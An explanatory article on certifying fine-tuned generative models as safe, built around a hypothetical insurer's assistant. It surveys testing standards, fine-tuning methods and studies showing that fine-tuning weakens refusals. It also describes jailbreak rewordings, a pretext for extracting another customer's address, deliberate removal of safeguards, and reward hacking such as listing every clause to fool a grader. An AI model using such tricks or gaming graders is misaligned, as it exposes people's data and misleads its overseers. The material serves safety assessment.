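# Can fine-tuning and assessment tools certify a generative model as safe for a given deployment?

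## What would it mean to certify a generative model for a deployment?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to an input (a prompt). A developer trains the program on a large body of data, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers (the weights) until it predicts that data well, rather than writing out its behaviour as rules. Most text generators pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A foundation model is a large generative model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many uses. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI's recommendations for companies that supply such models, gives content generation and conversational interfaces as typical uses.

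Organisations rarely give customers an unmodified foundation model. Many first fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and then build an application around it with written instructions, reference documents, filters, links to other software and a user interface. A deployment is that application in use by particular people, for a particular purpose, with particular permissions. The same foundation model can support both a poetry website and a hospital's enquiry desk, which would have to meet different requirements. For this reason, Partnership on AI wants application developers to evaluate the risks of their own use, whatever checks the model's supplier has already done.

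Someone has to approve or refuse a model's release. Scale AI, which sells testing and so has a commercial interest, reports on its page *Test & Evaluation* that governments and firms often ask it, "How do we ensure that AI is safe to deploy?" They want the answer beforehand because failures after release affect customers.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer takes an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and fine-tunes it on past correspondence. The insurer gives the assistant access to policy documents and customer records, and the assistant answers policyholders' questions in 10,000 conversations a day. The original developer cannot switch the assistant off if something goes wrong, so the insurer decides whether to release it and whether to withdraw it.

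The insurer worries about three failures. The assistant may misstate what a policy covers, for instance by saying it pays for a burst pipe when it excludes one. This loses the insurer money and goodwill, but staff can often correct the mistake. The assistant may also disclose another customer's data, such as an address or claims history, which can't be undone. Finally, it may give dangerous advice to someone who writes in distress, perhaps after a house fire. This last failure is probably the rarest, but it could lead to a death.

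A single safety score would hide the differences between these failures. At one failure in 1,000 conversations, the insurer would see ten a day. It might tolerate ten wrong statements about cover if staff caught most of them, but ten data leaks a day would be a scandal. The failure rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Suppose 20 of the day's conversations come from people in distress, and the assistant gives harmful advice in one in ten of them. Two people a day would then receive harmful advice, but the failure rate over all conversations would be only 0.02%.

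### Testing, assurance and certification

The insurer's engineers put 3,000 questions to the assistant and count the wrong answers. This is testing, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The result describes only those 3,000 answers, as those graders marked them. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stress that testing "does not include an attestation". A laboratory reports data, and vouching for a conclusion drawn from the data is a separate decision.

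NIST's glossary defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Test results supply some of those grounds, and records of how the engineers chose the training data, or interviews with the people who handle complaints, may supply others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest typically rests on a few weeks' work with remote access to the model and a little non-public information. The highest requires continuous verification designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. Usage varies, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examining the technology alone and "assurance" for examining the technology and process together.

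Certification is a statement by an accountable party that a defined object meets a defined standard under stated conditions. The standards profession uses the word more narrowly. ISO's plain-language guide, *Conformity assessment*, defines a certificate as written assurance from an independent body, while a firm that vouches for its own product issues a "supplier's declaration of conformity". A in-house declaration remains one even if the firm hires a consultant, because ISO/IEC class the work of an outside body that the supplier controls as the supplier's own. Carnahan and Phelps describe declarations as suited to cases where a lapse would do little harm, where penalties deter bad products or where someone can pull them from the market. Wrong statements about insurance cover might fit that description. Data leaks and dangerous advice fit it much less well, so the insurer's customers have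 more reason to want independent certification for those risks.

A certificate has two limits, whoever signs it. First, a statement of conformity does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee, according to *Attestation*, a page from the European data-sharing project Gaia-X that reproduces the ISO/IEC definition. Second, claims about future behaviour can be confirmed only as plausible, not as true. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, the "confirmation of truthfulness" of claims about things that have already happened, from validation, the "confirmation of plausibility for a specific intended use". An outsider can verify that the assistant gave four wrong answers in last week's test, but can only validate its fitness for next month's conversations.

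*AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing in large organisations, goes further and denies that testing can certify such systems as correct. Ordinary software has a specification, and a passed test is evidence that the program meets it. No specification lists the right reply to every sentence a policyholder might type, and the worst errors trigger no warning because they look like good answers. The paper therefore treats testing as continuous risk reduction, meant to gather evidence of acceptable behaviour and bound the remaining failures. This is a good argument against certifying that the assistant is always right. A certificate could still state that the assistant's error rate is within a stated limit, which is what most serious proposals amount to.

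### The four parts of a certificate

A usable certificate has four parts: the exact object being certified, the claim about it, the standard the object has to meet, and the conditions under which the claim stays valid.

A certificate has to cover something more specific than a named product. For the insurer, that is one checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) together with its instructions, documents, filters and settings. Mathematical rigour can make the scope very narrow. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives guarantees for models that grade the outputs of other models. Each guarantee holds for one model being graded, one procedure for picking words, one set of standing instructions and one population of prompts, which may include deliberate attacks. Anyone who changes the model or the mixture of prompts has to recompute the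 guarantee using labelled examples from the new mixture.

NIST's glossary gives a strict definition of a claim, taken from another international standard. A claim is a true-false statement that an unambiguously defined property stays within certain limits. It also limits the uncertainty about whether the property stays within them, and it applies for a stated duration under stated conditions. "Helpful and harmless" is not an unambiguously defined property, since two honest people could disagree about whether a given reply has it.

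The standard sets what counts as good enough and how to measure it, but meeting it in full does not show that a system is safe if the standard omits an important risk. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. Meeting a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element would not show that the pot is electrically safe. An insurer that tested its assistant only for abusive language would have the same problem. Carnahan and Phelps also separate design standards, which prescribe how to build a thing, from performance standards, which prescribe what it must do, and they prefer performance standards where possible. Under a design standard, an inspector could truthfully certify that the insurer's assistant has a privacy filter without knowing how often customer data gets past it.

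Conditions of validity cover the users, the purpose, the permissions and the events that end the certificate. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies how the rules of a deployment affect groups of interacting AI agents, calls for re-certification after any change to the model, the prompt, the available resources or the rules. Its test results do not carry over to a new deployment, so the new operator has to run the procedure again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists domain-specific fine-tuning and new tools, such as web search, among the changes that warrant retesting. Some changes happen outside the software. If the insurer rewrites its policies in April, answers that were right in March can become wrong even though the model has not changed.

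"This model is safe" leaves all four parts blank. It does not identify the version or the application around it, the harm in question, the measure of success, or the users and period covered. The insurer's marketing department might write something only slightly longer:

> We have tested our assistant thoroughly and it is safe for our customers.

No later event could show this to be false, because the insurer could call any given failure an exception. A checkable claim reads more like a contract:

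> Checkpoint 7, running with instruction set 12, the March policy documents and the current privacy filter, makes a wrong statement about cover in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, at 95% confidence. Two claims handlers judge each statement against the policy wording. The claim applies to questions in English from home and motor policyholders on the website, for six months or until the insurer changes the checkpoint, instructions, policy documents or filter.

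The phrase "at 95% confidence" means that the insurer used a test which a system at or above the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. The claim could be wrong, and a sceptic could check it. It doesn't cover data leaks or advice to people in distress, which need their own claims, limits and tests. No test can settle whether 1 in 1,000 is an acceptable rate, so the insurer has to choose that figure and defend it, perhaps under a regulator's oversight.

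### From test results to future conversations

Most certification programmes were developed for mass-produced goods such as kettles, where the worry is that the next unit will differ from the one tested. Copies of a checkpoint are identical, so the worry is instead that the next user will type something unlike anything in the test. Every certificate for a generative model therefore depends on an inference from tested inputs to untested ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) sets three conditions for that inference and regards them as the minimum for any empirical claim that reasons from a sample to a population.

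Certification requires **enough tests**, a condition Kaur calls statistical sufficiency. An assistant that errs once in 1,000 conversations would answer all 100 of the insurer's test questions correctly about 90% of the time, and one that errs once in 100 would do so about 37% of the time. A perfect score therefore does little to distinguish a tolerable assistant from one that errs ten times as often. Detecting rarer failures takes more tests, so a sample large enough to check answers about cover may be far too small to check for data leaks. Kaur calculates how many tests are needed, and a failure rate below which no practical test of this kind is large enough.

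**Tests that represent use.** The insurer's staff write test questions in full sentences with the correct product names. Policyholders misspell things, ask about two policies at once and leave out the fact that matters. Kaur discusses this problem as one of distributional validity, and argues that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption linking the two populations. Suppose all the assistant's failures occur in one kind of conversation that is rare in the test but common in real traffic. The test could then find no failures even though the deployed assistant fails often, and a longer test drawn from the same source would not help.

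Kaur also compared two well-known public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries to see how far apart the populations are in practice. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the queries came from ordinary use and, as Kaur grants, designers of attack prompts have a different aim. But it is a reason for an insurer not to certify everyday service based on a public attack benchmark (a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring rule).

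The insurer can do better than that by sampling from its years of real customer questions, though people may not ask a machine what they would ask a clerk. Even a representative sample can contain too few of the cases that matter most. If 20 conversations in 10,000 involve a person in distress, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about six. The insurer has to look for such cases, or have specialists write them, and then weigh the results separately.

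**Success that generalises beyond the test items.** In discussing structural generalisation, Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings of a harmful request from avoiding the harm however someone words it. Published attacks have got round a model's refusals by putting the request in the past tense, in another language, in code or in a role-play. The insurer's assistant might refuse "Give me the address of policyholder 48213" but give the address to someone who writes that he is filling in a form for his wife and needs the address on her file. The risk grows if engineers fine-tune the assistant on examples that resemble the test, since it may then pass only because it has learned the test. Kaur recommends testing several rewordings of each request and some families of attack that the developers have not seen, and publishing the gap between the results on known and new attacks.

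A fresh random sample of real conversations would address much of this, because no one can train a model on questions that nobody has asked yet. But it would not account for people who adapt. Someone who wants another customer's data will keep rewording the request until the assistant reveals it, so the conversations after release will differ from the ones the insurer sampled.

People disagree about whether anyone can meet all three conditions well enough to sign a certificate. Kaur argues that an assessment can justify a limited claim about a defined use, and that dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless is an overcorrection. The opposing view is that the evidence is too weak to support any certificate of safety. The AI Security Institute took a similar position in its early account of the field, judging the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certificates of safety.

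## How do organisations fine-tune a foundation model?

An organisation can greatly alter a foundation model's answers without changing its weights. It can write standing instructions, such as an order to answer only questions about home and motor policies, which the application places before every customer's message. It can add a few sample questions and answers for the model to copy. It can also set up retrieval, in which software searches the policy documents for passages that match the customer's question and inserts them into the prompt.

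Providers recommend trying other methods before fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Model optimization* tells developers to write tests, then work on the prompt, and to fine-tune only for some uses, since a good prompt may be all they need. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101* gives the same advice using the example of a fictional customer-support assistant. It recommends trying an existing model on representative enquiries and skipping fine-tuning if the model performs well enough. Microsoft sells fine-tuning, which makes this advice somewhat more credible.

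But a prompt has limited room, and the organisation pays for every word in it on every request. If the insurer's instructions and sample letters ran to 3,000 words, 10,000 conversations a day would use at least 30 million words, not counting the customers' questions. OpenAI lists shorter prompts among the benefits of fine-tuning, along with room for far more examples and the chance to use a smaller, cheaper model. These benefits concern cost and consistency, but Microsoft also suggests fine-tuning a model to follow company policies and regulations, a purpose closer to safety.

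### Supervised fine-tuning

Microsoft advises most customers to start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples that pair an input with the answer the organisation wants. The insurer would pair a policyholder's question with the reply a good claims handler sent. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* recommends including the application's best instructions in every example, and warns that the model may not perform as expected if it later runs with different ones.

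OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50 well-made ones. Microsoft considers ten too few to change a model's answers noticeably, and prefers hundreds or thousands. It also warns that a company that trains on large amounts of internal data without selecting the best examples may get a worse model than it expected. The insurer's archive will contain hurried replies, mistakes and letters about policies that no longer exist, so someone has to read it to choose suitable examples.

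The training program splits each desired answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works through them in order. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the part of the desired answer that comes before. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually comes next:

loss = −log p(next token | question, answer so far)

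The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program averages the loss over a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter that average, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. One setting on Microsoft's service makes the batch 0.2% of the examples, so 5,000 letters would give batches of ten and 500 updates in each pass through the data (an epoch).

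A few passes through the training letters usually improve the model, but too many make it memorise them and get worse at writing new ones, which is called overfitting. To detect this, engineers hold some pairs back from training and calculate the loss on those pairs after each pass. Suppose the held-out loss is 1.10 after the first pass, 0.95 after the second and 1.02 after the third, while the loss on the training letters keeps falling. The engineers would normally pick the checkpoint saved after the second pass. OpenAI and Microsoft both save a checkpoint after every pass and keep the last three. Microsoft cautions that repeating a run with the same settings and random seed can, in rare cases, give different results, so a certificate should identify the saved file as well as the training procedure.

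A low loss shows that the model predicts the wording of good letters, not that its answers are correct. Standard training gives every token in the answer the same weight. If the model predicts every token of a 60-token reply except the "not" in "your policy does not cover this", it gets the one important word wrong but still scores 98% on token accuracy, one of the measures that Microsoft reports to customers during training.

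Supervised fine-tuning works well for teaching a model anything an organisation can demonstrate, such as a format, a vocabulary or a way of opening a letter. It is less effective at teaching a model what not to do, because the examples contain only good answers. It also does not determine how the model will respond to questions unlike those in the examples.

### Low-rank adaptation

Retraining every weight in a large model is expensive, partly because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each weight that it updates. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. Much of a language model consists of large matrices, or grids of weights. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, into a new list Wx. LoRA freezes W and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product the program adds to it:

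output = Wx + BAx

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 values, so the program trains 131,072 in all, about 0.8% of the number in W. Engineers usually start B at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original until the first update.

Microsoft uses LoRA in its own service and describes it as approximating the original matrix, W, with one of lower rank. More accurately, the product BA approximates the change that full fine-tuning would make to W, which LoRA leaves unchanged.

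The 0.8% figure is a poor guide to risk because adding BA, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, can alter every entry of W. The rank limits how varied the changes are but does not limit their size. A LoRA run can transform a model's behaviour, so an assessor has no reason to test the result less thoroughly than a fully retrained model.

The trained matrices are saved in a small separate file called an adapter. The insurer could remove the adapter to get the original model back, or keep one adapter for home insurance and another for motor. A safety certificate would then have to name both the foundation model and the adapter.

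### Preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a model on choices between replies. It suits qualities such as tone, which are hard to specify through a single right answer. Suppose a policyholder writes to an insurer about a burst pipe that the policy excludes. One draft reply opens with the exclusion clause, while another offers sympathy and explains how to turn off the water before citing the same clause. Most people would choose the second reply, but few could write down the rule that makes it better.

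The older method has two stages. First, engineers train a separate reward model to give each reply a numerical score, r, so that the scores account for the choices people made:

p(reviewer prefers reply 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 88%. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies to new prompts and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more probable. It also subtracts a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those people compared.

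Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to a whole reply, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms inside the brackets are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63 at β = 0.1. The engineers choose β. In OpenAI's *Methods*, a higher value puts more weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model.

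Both methods train the model only on which of two replies people preferred. The DPO formula does not require either reply to be correct, although OpenAI describes a pair as one correct and one incorrect response. If both replies misstate the cover and reviewers choose the politer one, training still favours a wrong answer. The loss also depends only on how much more probable the preferred reply becomes relative to the other, so it can fall while both become less probable, and the formula does not determine which replies become more probable instead. These weaknesses matter less when the aim is to adjust style. OpenAI recommends DPO for getting the right tone in chat messages and the right focus in summaries, and Microsoft adds subjective qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

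### Reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the reviewers' choices with a grader. The organisation supplies questions, usually with reference answers, and the model attempts to answer them. The grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning that led to high scores. At a 2025 conference summarised by AI Engineer, an OpenAI employee described supervised fine-tuning as imitation, DPO as "more like this, less like that" and reinforcement fine-tuning as "learn to figure it out".

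The grader can be a short program or another model. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (Lee, 2025) introduced a Microsoft tool that lets customers write their own scoring code, which typically returns a number between 0 and 1. The same post describes reinforcement fine-tuning as slower and more expensive than supervised fine-tuning. However, reinforcement fine-tuning can need few questions. *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry* (Muralidharan, 2025) put the starting point at 100.

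The insurer might collect 300 questions about whether a policy pays, each with an answer that two claims handlers agree on. A grader that checked only for "yes" or "no" would reward many lucky guesses. Microsoft says the method works best where guessing is difficult and experts would consistently agree on one answer. The insurer could therefore also require the model to name the right policy clause, and award a point only when both the answer and the clause match.

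Even then, the model may score well without doing what the organisation wants, which engineers call reward hacking. If the grader accepts any reply that contains the right clause number, the model can earn full marks by listing every clause in the policy. Lee says customers used to discover problems such as reward hacking only after paying for a whole run. Microsoft now shows them the graded answers at each checkpoint.

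Business outcomes are riskier targets. Snowflake's *Cortex Training*, which announces a service the company sells, suggests rewarding a customer-service model for resolving issues, complying with policy and keeping costs down. Training may sacrifice anything the grader does not measure. If the insurer counted an issue as resolved whenever the policyholder stopped writing, the model could earn rewards by discouraging people from writing back.

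### Fine-tuning services in 2026

The insurer can train its open-weight model on its own computers or rent a service such as Fireworks AI, which trains open-weight models for customers. The options for proprietary models depend more on the provider's plans.

| Provider | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, existing customers only | GPT-4.1 family; GPT-4o for images | GPT-4.1 family | o4-mini |
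| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families; four open-weight models in preview | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 family | o4-mini; GPT-5 with restricted access |
| Fireworks AI | Open-weight families including DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Llama | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. From 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Their models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying foundation models. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for o4-mini, the only model on which it offers reinforcement fine-tuning. A company that had certified a deployment built on a fine-tuned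 o4-mini would have to start again with different weights.

Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to a restricted general release in May. In June it announced *Frontier Tuning* (2026), which is in private preview and applies reinforcement learning to a company's own data and processes.

Other firms focus on open-weight models. Snowflake offers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a choice between LoRA and training all the weights. Together AI offers both methods in *Together Post-Training* for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and promises customers ownership of the result. This helps with certification, because an insurer that holds its own copy of the weights can keep the certified checkpoint for as long as it likes.

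### Tone, product knowledge and refusals

To adjust the model's tone, the insurer would begin with supervised fine-tuning on several hundred of its best letters. If reviewers still found the replies cold, the insurer could ask them to choose between pairs of replies and use DPO to train the model on their choices.

Product knowledge is different because it changes. Suppose in April the insurer raises the excess on its home policy (the part of a claim that the customer pays) from £250 to £350, but the model has learned the old figure from thousands of past letters. No one can correct a fact in the weights as they would in a document, so the engineers have to write new examples, train a new checkpoint and test it, and the model may still occasionally give the old figure. With retrieval, staff replace the policy document the same day, and anyone can check a reply against the passage that the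 software supplied. The insurer's certificate would still lapse, since it names the March documents, but the weights would be the same and the new tests could concentrate on the changed terms.

Customer records are even worse to train on, because a model that has memorised a customer's address may repeat it to anyone. Retrieval software, by contrast, can be limited to the records of the person who has logged in. OpenAI nevertheless says one benefit of fine-tuning is that it can use sensitive data without including it in every request.

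Retrieval can also fail, either because the software fetches the wrong passage or because the model misreads the right one. Training can reduce misreadings, using either supervised examples that include a policy passage and an answer drawn from it, or the grader that checks for the right clause. The insurer would thus train the model to read policies that are kept in a database.

The foundation model's developer does most of the training that teaches the model to refuse requests, using the same methods. For supervised fine-tuning, engineers write dangerous requests and pair them with refusals. For preference tuning, they collect pairs of replies. In some pairs the better reply declines a harmful request, and in others it answers a harmless request that sounds alarming. In reinforcement learning, a grader can score replies against a written policy on what the model should refuse.

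The insurer can add refusals of its own. A 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* includes a training example for an Xbox support assistant, in which a user asks whether the Xbox is better than the PlayStation. The assistant apologises, says it can't offer personal opinions and asks whether the user has a problem with the console. The insurer could write similar examples for requests about other people's policies, and use preference pairs to train the model to prefer a refusal that directs a person in distress to help over a curt one. It would also need examples of legitimate requests, or the assistant might start refusing customers who ask about their own records.

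The developer's refusals and the model's general abilities depend on the same weights, so there is no separate safety component that the insurer could leave alone while it trains the rest. The insurer's training changes those weights or, with LoRA, adds BA to them. Freezing W does not protect the refusals, because the assistant runs on W + BA. If the insurer's 5,000 letters are all ordinary correspondence about claims and cover, the supervised loss does not penalise an update that improves the letters but weakens a refusal. OpenAI therefore checks customers' fine-tuned models for harmful output before it allows their use, but an insurer with an open-weight model has to arrange its own checks.

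## Does a model stay safe after fine-tuning?

Training on the insurer's 5,000 letters could weaken the model's refusals, even though the letters contain nothing dangerous. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a few harmful examples could remove a model's refusals, and that harmless examples weakened them too. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat both gave more harmful answers, on average, after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with suitable answers.

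Other teams then showed how easily someone can remove refusals on purpose. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. One team used LoRA to fine-tune models on a harmful dataset, which cut their refusal rate for unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%. Another removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. The insurer doesn't want to remove refusals, but a third team found that even a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless dataset can reduce safety. The insurer's archive could contain such examples if a few clerks once gave out another customer's details in letters that nobody has removed.

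### Repeated runs on harmless data

Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada tested whether safety scores for fine-tuned models are stable enough to compare. They used two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion weights) and Mistral-7B-v0.3 (about seven billion). They fine-tuned each with LoRA on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from either Dolly or Alpaca, leaving out questions about safety. They trained for five passes through the data and saved a checkpoint after each. They repeated this with five random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Including a side experiment, this produced 150 checkpoints.

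The test was SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, with ten in each of 44 categories. The categories include insults, threats, terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical or legal advice. A grader model checks whether each answer gives substantial help with the request. The score is the share of requests that the model fulfils, so lower is better.

Both models became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning on either dataset, and further passes through the data either raised the score again or left it at the higher level. The size of the increase was harder to measure. After four passes through Dolly, Llama scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 dangerous requests out of 440. Fraser and colleagues attribute this gap to the seed, but it seems to come from their tests at a temperature of 0.7, where the model picks its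 words partly at random. Some of the gap is probably due to that randomness rather than a difference between the checkpoints.

The variation between runs is another reason for the insurer's certificate to name the saved checkpoint. Even for one checkpoint, a single refusal is weak evidence of safety. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a tuned Llama model given the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students rebuked the user in one answer and wrote xenophobic remarks in another.

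The scores count fulfilled requests, which are not always harmful. When a user asked for insults to use at a family dinner, the tuned Llama model produced a vague sentence about the economy and the tuned Mistral model produced a list of obscenities, and the grader counted both as fulfilment. It is also unclear which versions of the models the team started from. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned but links to the plain versions, which Meta and Mistral publish separately. If the team used the plain versions, the models would have refused fewer requests before fine-tuning, and the figures may not carry over to a model with thorough safety training.

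In the side experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but trained Llama on its own answers to them. The procedure was otherwise the same, but this model ended up much less harmful than the one trained on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, it became safer after one pass, then ended slightly less safe than it started. So the damage comes mainly from training on answers that differ from what the model would have written, rather than from the training procedure itself. The insurer can't avoid this, because it is fine-tuning the model to write letters unlike the ones it writes now.

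The hosted model GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer harmful requests after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI added safeguards beyond its routine check of tuned models. Even so, some of the tuned model's answers were more abusive than any they saw from the original.

### The amount of training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, varied the number of examples and the training method. They started with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then made two more versions of each with extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then trained all six models on harmless examples from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark that drew a harmful answer, averaged over two seeds.

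| Starting model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
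| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The results for training all the weights are less relevant to a real deployment, although they look the most alarming. Training on 5,000 examples lowered the released Llama model's score from 69% to 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. That run damaged most of what the model could do, which the insurer would notice before release. With LoRA, the same model still scored 65% on the exam but gave harmful answers to 45% of the dangerous requests, so an insurer that checked only the quality of the letters might see nothing wrong.

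A safety test on a small pilot might also mislead the insurer. After LoRA fine-tuning on 100 examples, the released Llama model was slightly safer than before training, but with 5,000 examples, the number of letters in the insurer's archive, it was far less safe.

Other evidence suggests smaller losses. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three small models on public healthcare, legal and finance data, again with LoRA, and gave each 200 harmful requests. Gemma-2 2B failed to refuse 1.5% of them before training, 11.8% after healthcare training, 4.3% after finance and 2.2% after legal. Llama 3.2 1B started at 8.5% and ended between 10.2% and 13.3%. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before training. For the two models with safety training, the average rise was 3.3 percentage points, including runs on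 deliberately misleading data. An earlier version of the paper reported a collapse in Llama's refusals after legal training, which turned out to be a scoring error.

The larger loss in Paramkusham's study was in accuracy. After healthcare or finance training, Gemma dropped six or seven points out of 100 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama gained about two points after legal or finance training. For an insurer whose most frequent failure is likely to be a wrong statement about cover, a drop in accuracy could matter as much as a drop in refusals.

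The difference between these results may come from the training material. Alpaca and Dolly consist of instructions for the model to carry out, so training on them rewards compliance with whatever the user asks. Much of Paramkusham's data consists of exam questions and short classification tasks, which have less to do with requests. Neither paper tests this explanation, and Qwen's 9.1% in the table shows that the model matters too. But the insurer's letters are mostly full replies to people who want something, so they resemble Alpaca more than an exam, and it would be prudent to plan for the larger losses.

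### Medical models and their base models

Several developers have published medical versions of open-weight models, so researchers can test each one against the model it came from.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, tested 22 models, including two general models and their medical counterparts. Each three-turn conversation begins with an innocent question and works up to a request that violates a Japan Medical Association guideline, for instance by breaching a patient's confidentiality. Two grader models score every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60, and II-Medical-8B, a medical model built from it, averaged 4.50. The 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3 scored 6.40, and its medical counterpart scored 4.85.

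The drop was larger for the larger model, which is a reason not to assume that larger models retain their refusals better. But both medical models come from one developer, so the comparison is better evidence about that developer's training than about medical training in general. The conversations were also designed to pressure the models, and the median score across all 22 models fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. Most policyholders will not apply such pressure, but someone trying to get another customer's address might.

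A broader comparison, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), found no consistent effect. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to give one patient another's medication. A grader model judged whether each response violated medical ethics. Seven of the 14 medical models had lower violation rates than their base models. On average, the medical models' rates were 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference well within what chance could produce.

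Results differed widely between developers around that average. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its base model at four billion weights and safer at 27 billion. Many of the base models were also already unsafe in this setting, so fine-tuning could not make them much worse. Models in the Llama family violated medical ethics in 81% of cases on average, and none did so in fewer than 60%. The study is good evidence against the claim that specialist training always makes a model less safe, but the insurer cannot use it to predict whether its own model would become more or less safe.

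Refusals are only part of safety. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested whether models keep to a correct judgement when the patient's story becomes confusing. In one test, the patient contradicts the evidence, for example by denying that he drinks when his blood tests indicate alcohol-related liver damage. Qwen3-8B reversed 27% of its correct judgements in this test, and a medically tuned version reversed 50% (14 of 28). An insurance assistant would meet the same kind of pressure from a policyholder who wrongly insists that his policy covers burst pipes.

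Shen and colleagues also changed details, such as a patient's age or gender, that should not have affected the model's judgement. Qwen3-8B gave consistent judgements for 85% of 40 pairs of cases, and the tuned version for 67.5%. These samples are small, and the paper's significance test for the second result compares the tuned model with other, larger models rather than with Qwen3-8B. The claim that tuning worsened every measure is also too strong, because the tuned model was slightly better at extracting facts from emotional accounts, though both versions did this very badly. The results still matter for certification because the models looked similar on tidy cases and differed mainly on messy ones.

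### Why harmless training weakens refusals

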